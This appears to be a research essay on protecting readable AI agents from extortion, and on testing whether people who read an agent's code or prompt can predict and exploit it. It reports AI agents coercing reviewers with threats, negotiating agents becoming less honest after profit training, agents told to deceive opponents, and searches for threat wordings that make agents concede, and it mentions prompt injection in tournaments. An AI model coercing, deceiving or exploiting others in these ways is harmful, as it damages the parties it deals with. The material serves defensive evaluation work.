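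Trusted execution environments come close to such a box. They are protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders what code they are running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains how an agent inside one could commit to forgetting what it has read if there is no deal. But researchers have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware by observing its timing and memory use. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who must describe an invention to sell it. If the invention is worth more than the hardware can protect, she still does better by disclosing part of it than by disclosing nothing.

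### Revealing only a similarity score

Agents can cooperate even if each receives only one number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a program that receives a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ. For example, in one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player adds either 1 to her own payoff or 3 to the other's. Each program has a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no larger than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

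If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers hers to 0.9 so that her program defects more often. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so her program cooperates only if its random amount is at most 0.8, and the other's only if its amount is at most 0.9. Defecting 20% of the time raises her average payoff by 0.2, but the other program now defects 10% of the time, which lowers it by 0.3. She is therefore better off leaving her threshold at 1.

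With a suitable measure, one number can support every outcome that full readability can. The paper also proves that in symmetric games of this kind, under some natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could submit a copy of the other's program. This excludes the unequal deals that full readability allows. The result doesn't protect a target of extortion, because a threatener and her target have different actions to choose from.

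The score reveals neither the agent's code nor its concession threshold, so a threatener will find it harder to tailor threats or search for weak inputs. But she may learn a lot from repeated scores. If the measure above had no noise, a test program with a threshold of 0 would get a score equal to the other program's threshold. With noise, she could average the results of many tests.

Learning to use the score is also difficult. Neural networks that learned by repeatedly adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. After the networks were pretrained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs, they reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

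Language models respond to similarity scores without special training, but not always sensibly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

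The researchers also told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two of the five treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. When models judged similarity for themselves, they often rated each other as highly similar despite giving very different answers to hard exam questions. A threatener who can forge or inflate the score could therefore get an agent to cooperate while she defects. The agent should accept a score only from a source it can verify, and only if the score measures how the other side behaves in similar situations.

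### Verdicts and limits on questions

An intermediary could read both programs and report only whether they would cooperate. Neither side could then search the other's code or tailor a threat to the figures in it, but both would have to trust the intermediary. Canetti and colleagues recount how Goethe gave his lawyer a secret reserve price to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his works. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

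Even an honest intermediary reveals something with each verdict. Suppose the threatener knows only that her threat would do the target between 0 and 100 in harm. Before making her demand, she can ask the intermediary whether the target would pay a given sum. As before, the target pays any demand up to the harm, and carrying out the threat costs the threatener 20.

| Questions answered | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss |
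|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 32 |
| One | 28 | 34 |
| Three | 44 | 44 |
| No limit | 50 | 50 |

If she can ask one question, she gains most by asking whether the target would pay 60. She demands 60 if the answer is yes and 20 if it is no. The target loses only slightly more than before, because most of her extra gain comes from fewer failed threats.

But one answer can also lead her to make threats she wouldn't otherwise have made. If preparing a threat costs her another 20, she threatens nobody when she has to guess. If she can ask one question, she threatens the targets that would pay 60, and the average loss across all targets rises from 0 to 24. An intermediary should therefore answer questions about cooperation but not about how much an agent would pay.

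Limiting the number of questions an agent will answer makes it harder to search for inputs that make it give in. The limit has to apply to all askers combined, because a threatener can ask under several names, but a rival could then use up the allowance and leave honest partners without answers. No limit works against someone who has an ordinary copy of the agent. Schlegel and Sun describe one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets, but in practice these need secure hardware.

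Hiding the most an agent will pay helps only if others can't infer it from what the agent does. If an agent pays one threatener 30 and refuses another's demand for 45, anyone who learns of both can infer that its threshold is between the two. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because they hide the agent's rule but not the outcome. The owner can keep payments confidential, but a threatener who was paid still knows the amount. If the agent never pays threateners, its refusals don't reveal a threshold.

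### Who discloses first

If two owners exchange programs one after the other, the second can read the first program before choosing her own. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a cryptographic commitment scheme that prevents this. Both sides send their programs sealed and then open them, as with sealed envelopes for settling a game of Chicken. They may still discover that they have sealed incompatible demands.

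One side might also read the other's program and then refuse to reveal its own. Secure hardware can prevent this by releasing both programs together. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for selling an invention, where the hardware releases the details and the commitment to pay in a single transaction.

Agents can disclose one action at a time instead of exchanging whole programs. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes what it will do in the current situation, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if every agent commits. Zhu and colleagues prove that this mechanism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

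A threatener can't use this system to bind herself to punish a refusal, because if the target rejects the plan, she is no longer bound by it either. But the agents learn nothing about how the others would act in other situations, so the system doesn't deter threats she makes credible by other means.

The owner should publish the agent's refusal policy before any simultaneous exchange, because a threatener may commit to a threat before the two sides open their messages. The owner should also publish proof that the agent is running the policy, but doesn't have to publish any thresholds.

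Publishing a refusal early makes it harder for a rival to commit first, but the owner can then no longer pay if the harm turns out to be far larger than the demand. The proof is also meaningless unless the definition of a threat is public, which lets threateners look for harms the definition doesn't cover. An owner who is unsure of the definition could publish a refusal that covers only the clearest cases and extend it later, but a threatener might commit in the meantime to a threat the refusal doesn't yet cover.

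## Testing whether AI agents can be exploited by those who read them

Before an owner publishes an agent's code, weights or prompt, she can test whether readers can exploit it. The test has three steps, which check whether a reader can predict what the agent will do, whether the reader can gain from those predictions, and how much the agent loses to the best exploiter anyone can find. An agent can do well on one step and badly on the next, so the owner needs all three.

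### Comparing a readable agent with a hidden one

Suppose a threatener reads an agent's prompt and then extracts an average of 30 from the agent. The owner can't tell how much reading the prompt helped the threatener, who might have extracted 28 without reading it. Each step therefore needs a second condition in which the same threatener faces the same agent without having read the prompt. The difference in the average amount extracted is the effect of reading.

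Everything else should stay the same, including both sides' models, settings and tools, the payoffs, the reader's instructions and the number of messages. Smith and colleagues' experiments on coercion changed both the agents' instructions and their number of chances to win approval. Agents instructed to influence a reviewer could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

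The tester must also make sure that readers can't predict a hidden agent by other means. A reader built on the same model as the agent may be able to predict it without reading anything, so the tester should include readers built on other models and not tell them which model they face. In some runs, the tester can give the reader a different agent's prompt to check that the reader is using the prompt's contents.

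Small tests can miss substantial effects. With 100 runs per condition, Smith and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points or more for a given pair of models. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the concession rate from 50% to 60% needs nearly 400 runs per condition.

### Can the reader predict the agent?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, then ran the programs to check. In one version of the test, they removed the comments and replaced the programs' names with meaningless labels. In another, they scrambled every name in the code.

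The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 88% of the relabelled programs and 84% of the scrambled ones, so it was mostly following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step before answering also made a large difference, raising the accuracy of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40% to 80% on the original code.

These models are old, and current ones probably predict better. The question was also easier than the one a threatener faces, because she needs to know how much an agent will pay and which wordings of a threat will make it pay. But if she can run the code, she can answer a question like Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's without any skill at reading code.

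The models were less accurate on programs that randomise. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a program that cooperates 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, and even someone who understood it perfectly would often mispredict a run of ten rounds. The tester should ask readers for probabilities instead. The threat that demands 40 and costs 20 to carry out is worth making against an agent that concedes 40% of the time but not against one that concedes 30% of the time, so a reader has to be able to distinguish the two.

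An agent that is supposed to randomise may be easier to predict than its owner thinks. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. None followed the probabilities reliably unless it could call a tool that returned a random number, and showing the models their own earlier choices didn't solve the problem. An owner who writes "concede 30% of the time" in a prompt can't assume the agent will do so.

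Averages can hide such failures. In one of Foster's games, a player should choose each of two options half the time. In all 1,440 trials, Gemma 4, a model from Google, chose whichever option came first in the prompt. Foster put each option first in half the trials, so the overall figures looked like perfect randomisation. Yet anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice. The tester should therefore measure how predictable the agent is for each exact wording of the prompt.

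Asking a reader what it expects may also miss some of what it has worked out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used simple statistical models to recover hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activity of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In four of five tasks, this was more accurate than asking the language models directly. Someone with an agent's weights might use the same method to find out what the agent has inferred about her.

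### Can the reader gain from what she knows?

Models that predict well don't always play well. Sobotka and colleagues recovered models' beliefs and found that acting optimally on them would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did better on a related measure. The best response to its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three.

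*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether negotiators gain from information about the other side, and included a hidden condition. A buyer and a seller, both built on Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms of a car sale, with 100 negotiations per condition. In one condition, the seller's prompt included a ranking of the buyer's priorities and an instruction to use them as leverage. In the table, a score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means a side's ideal deal.

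| | Buyer's priorities hidden | Seller told the buyer's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's average score | 0.446 | 0.402 |
| Buyer's average score | 0.650 | 0.719 |
| Negotiations without a deal | 13% | 22% |

The information seems to have made the seller's deals worse and the buyer's better. These averages appear to exclude failed negotiations. If those count as 0, the seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays close to 0.56. The seller's drop in the table is small enough that it could be due to chance, but when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained and the seller did not.

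The sellers often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in their written reasoning. They then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also had both sides plan a trade before every offer, with one thing to give and one to ask for, but this didn't make the deals more efficient.

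An extortionist would most like to know the maximum the other side will pay, which a ranking of priorities doesn't include. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller haggle over cheap goods such as rice or soap, each with a price limit. Some agents, the readers, were given the other side's limit, but the other side never knew theirs. The table shows what share of the gap between the two limits the reader captured.

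| Model | Seller, buyer's limit hidden | Seller, buyer's limit known | Buyer, seller's limit hidden | Buyer, seller's limit known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

Every model did worse when it knew the other side's limit. Theory predicts the opposite, since an informed seller could hold out for a price just below the buyer's limit. Instead, the uninformed side made ambitious offers and the informed side moved towards them.

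Training can supply the missing skill, so an owner shouldn't take much comfort from this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer, with a reward based only on its own profit. Training raised the buyer's share by 34 to 37 percentage points when the seller's limit was visible to it, but by only 10 to 14 points when each side's limit was hidden from the other. The seller's limit had also been visible during training, however, so the larger gain may only reflect the conditions the buyer was trained in.

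Training sellers had similar effects. In one case the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. The trained agents also became less honest, although lying was not part of the reward. On a scale from 0 to 4, another model rated buyers 0.35 lower for honesty after training and sellers up to 0.72 lower. The trained agents' opponents were small models that couldn't reason before answering, and stronger agents might have resisted better. Even so, an agent that loses nothing to an off-the-shelf reader may still lose to one trained for profit.

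The readers in these negotiations learned facts about the other side but never saw its decision procedure. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied repeated games in which agents could read their opponent's. Agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game, then read the opponent's program and rewrote their own, for ten cycles in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive whenever that raised their payoff.

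All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, but the exploitation was moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. The results depended on the game:

- In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable.
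- In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. There, the agents that only maximised their payoff took over.

Every agent could read its opponent's code, so we can't tell how much of the exploitation depended on reading it. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less later, when the agents could also learn from earlier games. Agents that saw only their opponents' past moves might have exploited them just as much.

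### How much depends on the prompt

Changing the prompt can change the result of a negotiation even if nobody reads anything new. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts told both agents how patient each side was, meaning how much of a deal's value it lost with each round of delay. Buyers got 71% of the profit when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40% when the seller was much more patient. The equilibrium shares would have been about 91% and 13%.

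Liang and Xu could explain only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total variation. It was the strongest influence they tested, but knowing it still leaves the result of any single negotiation very uncertain.

The choice of model mattered too. When both sides used the same model, buyers averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% as a seller against models from the other two companies. Knowing only which company made an agent's model may therefore give a reader some advantage.

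Both sides always knew both patience figures, so Liang and Xu's results don't show what would happen if one side hid its own. An owner can also give the agent a figure that differs from the real cost of delay. When delay really cost little, all nine models did best on average as sellers with the accurate figure, but five did better as buyers with a figure that understated their patience. Owners therefore can't assume that an agent will get better terms by appearing more patient to those who read its prompt.

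### How does the agent fare against the best exploiter?

The attacks on Go programs and the prompt injection in the MIT competition showed that ordinary opponents can miss serious weaknesses. The last step therefore tests the agent against an opponent whose only purpose is to exploit it.

Foster's games show how much such an opponent can gain. The model chooses Top or Bottom and its opponent chooses Left or Right. In one version the prizes, with the model's first, are:

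| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Model plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, the model plays Top half the time, despite the $80 prize, because any other odds would help the opponent predict it. The model then averages $18.75 and the opponent $15. But in games with payoffs in these proportions, all six models played Top in at least 95% of trials when they could reason first. Against a model that plays Top 97% of the time, an opponent who always plays Right averages $19.70, and the model averages $10.30.

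Foster also worked out how much an opponent fitted to each model's choices would gain over its equilibrium payoff.

| Model | Without a random number tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |

The tool removed more than half of the opponent's gain in every case, but five of the six models remained exploitable. The fitted opponent learned from the models' past choices and didn't read their weights or code, so anyone with a copy of an agent could do the same.

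When a tester tries many messages, some will look effective by luck. Suppose an agent concedes 10% of the time whatever the wording, and she tries 1,000 wordings 20 times each. About two of them will succeed in more than a third of their trials, which would make the threat for 40 look profitable. She should run the best candidates again on fresh trials and report only those results. She should also report how many wordings she tried, because a longer search might have found a more effective one.

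Players in the game run by Glass already read each other's prompts. A commenter warned that the game would reward strategies written to manipulate the model that reads them, and the reply was that reviewers reject clear attempts at prompt injection. That rule makes sense for a tournament about cooperation, but a security test should accept those entries because they are among the attacks it is meant to find.

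Resistance to threats is also hard to test, because some models refuse to make them. In Smith and colleagues' reviewing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of the runs that called for it. Approvals rose by about 15 percentage points in the runs where agents tried to coerce, compared with 6 points across all runs. The 15-point figure is probably too high, since it leaves out many runs. Still, an owner who tests an agent only against a model that often refuses to make threats will overestimate how well the agent resists them.

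Testers also can't easily tell what a threat achieved when it comes with arguments. Nearly all the approvals that followed a threat came either in the reviewer's first reply or after the attacker had also argued its case. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these tasks, yet it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. Testers should therefore include runs with the same arguments and no threat.

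### Commitments that rule out better deals

An agent can also do badly by committing itself too early. If it locks in a demand, it may be unable to accept a safe Pareto improvement later, such as settling a dispute by lottery instead of a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests for this. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, lists the failures they should look for:

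- The model makes or recommends a commitment that could rule out such improvements, even if only because a user asked for it.
- It doesn't suggest an improvement when one is clearly advisable.
- It misunderstands what counts as an improvement after receiving material that defines the term.
- It rejects an improvement because of a mistake about the other side's incentives, or treats disputed questions as settled.
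- It has the time and tools to look into alternatives before a major decision, but commits without doing so.

The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, then to more realistic simulated environments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) adds a suggested workflow and a rough account of what counts as a clear failure. The Center doesn't appear to have published any scores yet, though DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given a lot of background material.

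DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of prompts. If a model fails on 1% of them, a tester who tries 20 prompts has an 82% chance of seeing no failures, and needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is also uncertain how well results from today's models will apply to later ones. The tests focus on clear mistakes because training a model to bargain differently in general could have harmful side effects.

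### The experiment still to be done

None of these studies measures what a threatener gains by reading a target and then committing to punish a refusal. Smith and colleagues come closest, and they know of no earlier study specifically about coercion between AI agents. Their attackers could inflict harm and look up the documents that reviewers had to apply. But the attackers could choose whether to carry out a threat, and the study doesn't compare readable targets with hidden ones. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a failure to agree left both sides with nothing, so neither could threaten to do more than walk away. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* does measure responses to threats, but the model's prompt specifies which threats to give in to.

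An owner could run the missing experiment on her own agent. The threatener names a demand, and software automatically carries out the threat if the agent refuses, so the threatener can't back down. As in the earlier calculation, the harm varies between 0 and 100 and punishing a refusal costs the threatener 20. In the hidden condition, she knows only the range of possible harms and expects the agent to pay any demand up to the harm. In the readable condition, she sees the agent's rule and the size of the harm before she commits. If she plays as well as possible, the averages are:

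| Agent's rule | Threatener's gain, hidden | Threatener's gain, readable | Agent's loss, hidden | Agent's loss, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays any demand up to the harm | 16 | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Never pays | −20 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

With 100 encounters per condition, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 in the threatener's gain from the agent that pays. If an agent is prompted never to pay but its results look like those in the first row, its owner shouldn't publish the prompt. Some runs should look like ordinary work in case the model recognises tests, a possibility Smith and colleagues did little to control for.

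The same agent should also be tested with conditional cooperators, since none of these studies compares what cooperators gain from reading an agent with what extortionists gain. Suppose cooperators trade with the agent only if they can read it, and each trade earns the agent 10. When readable, the agent that pays threateners loses an extra 18 per threatener, so it benefits from being readable only if threateners make up less than about 36% of those it meets. The agent that never pays benefits from being readable to both groups.
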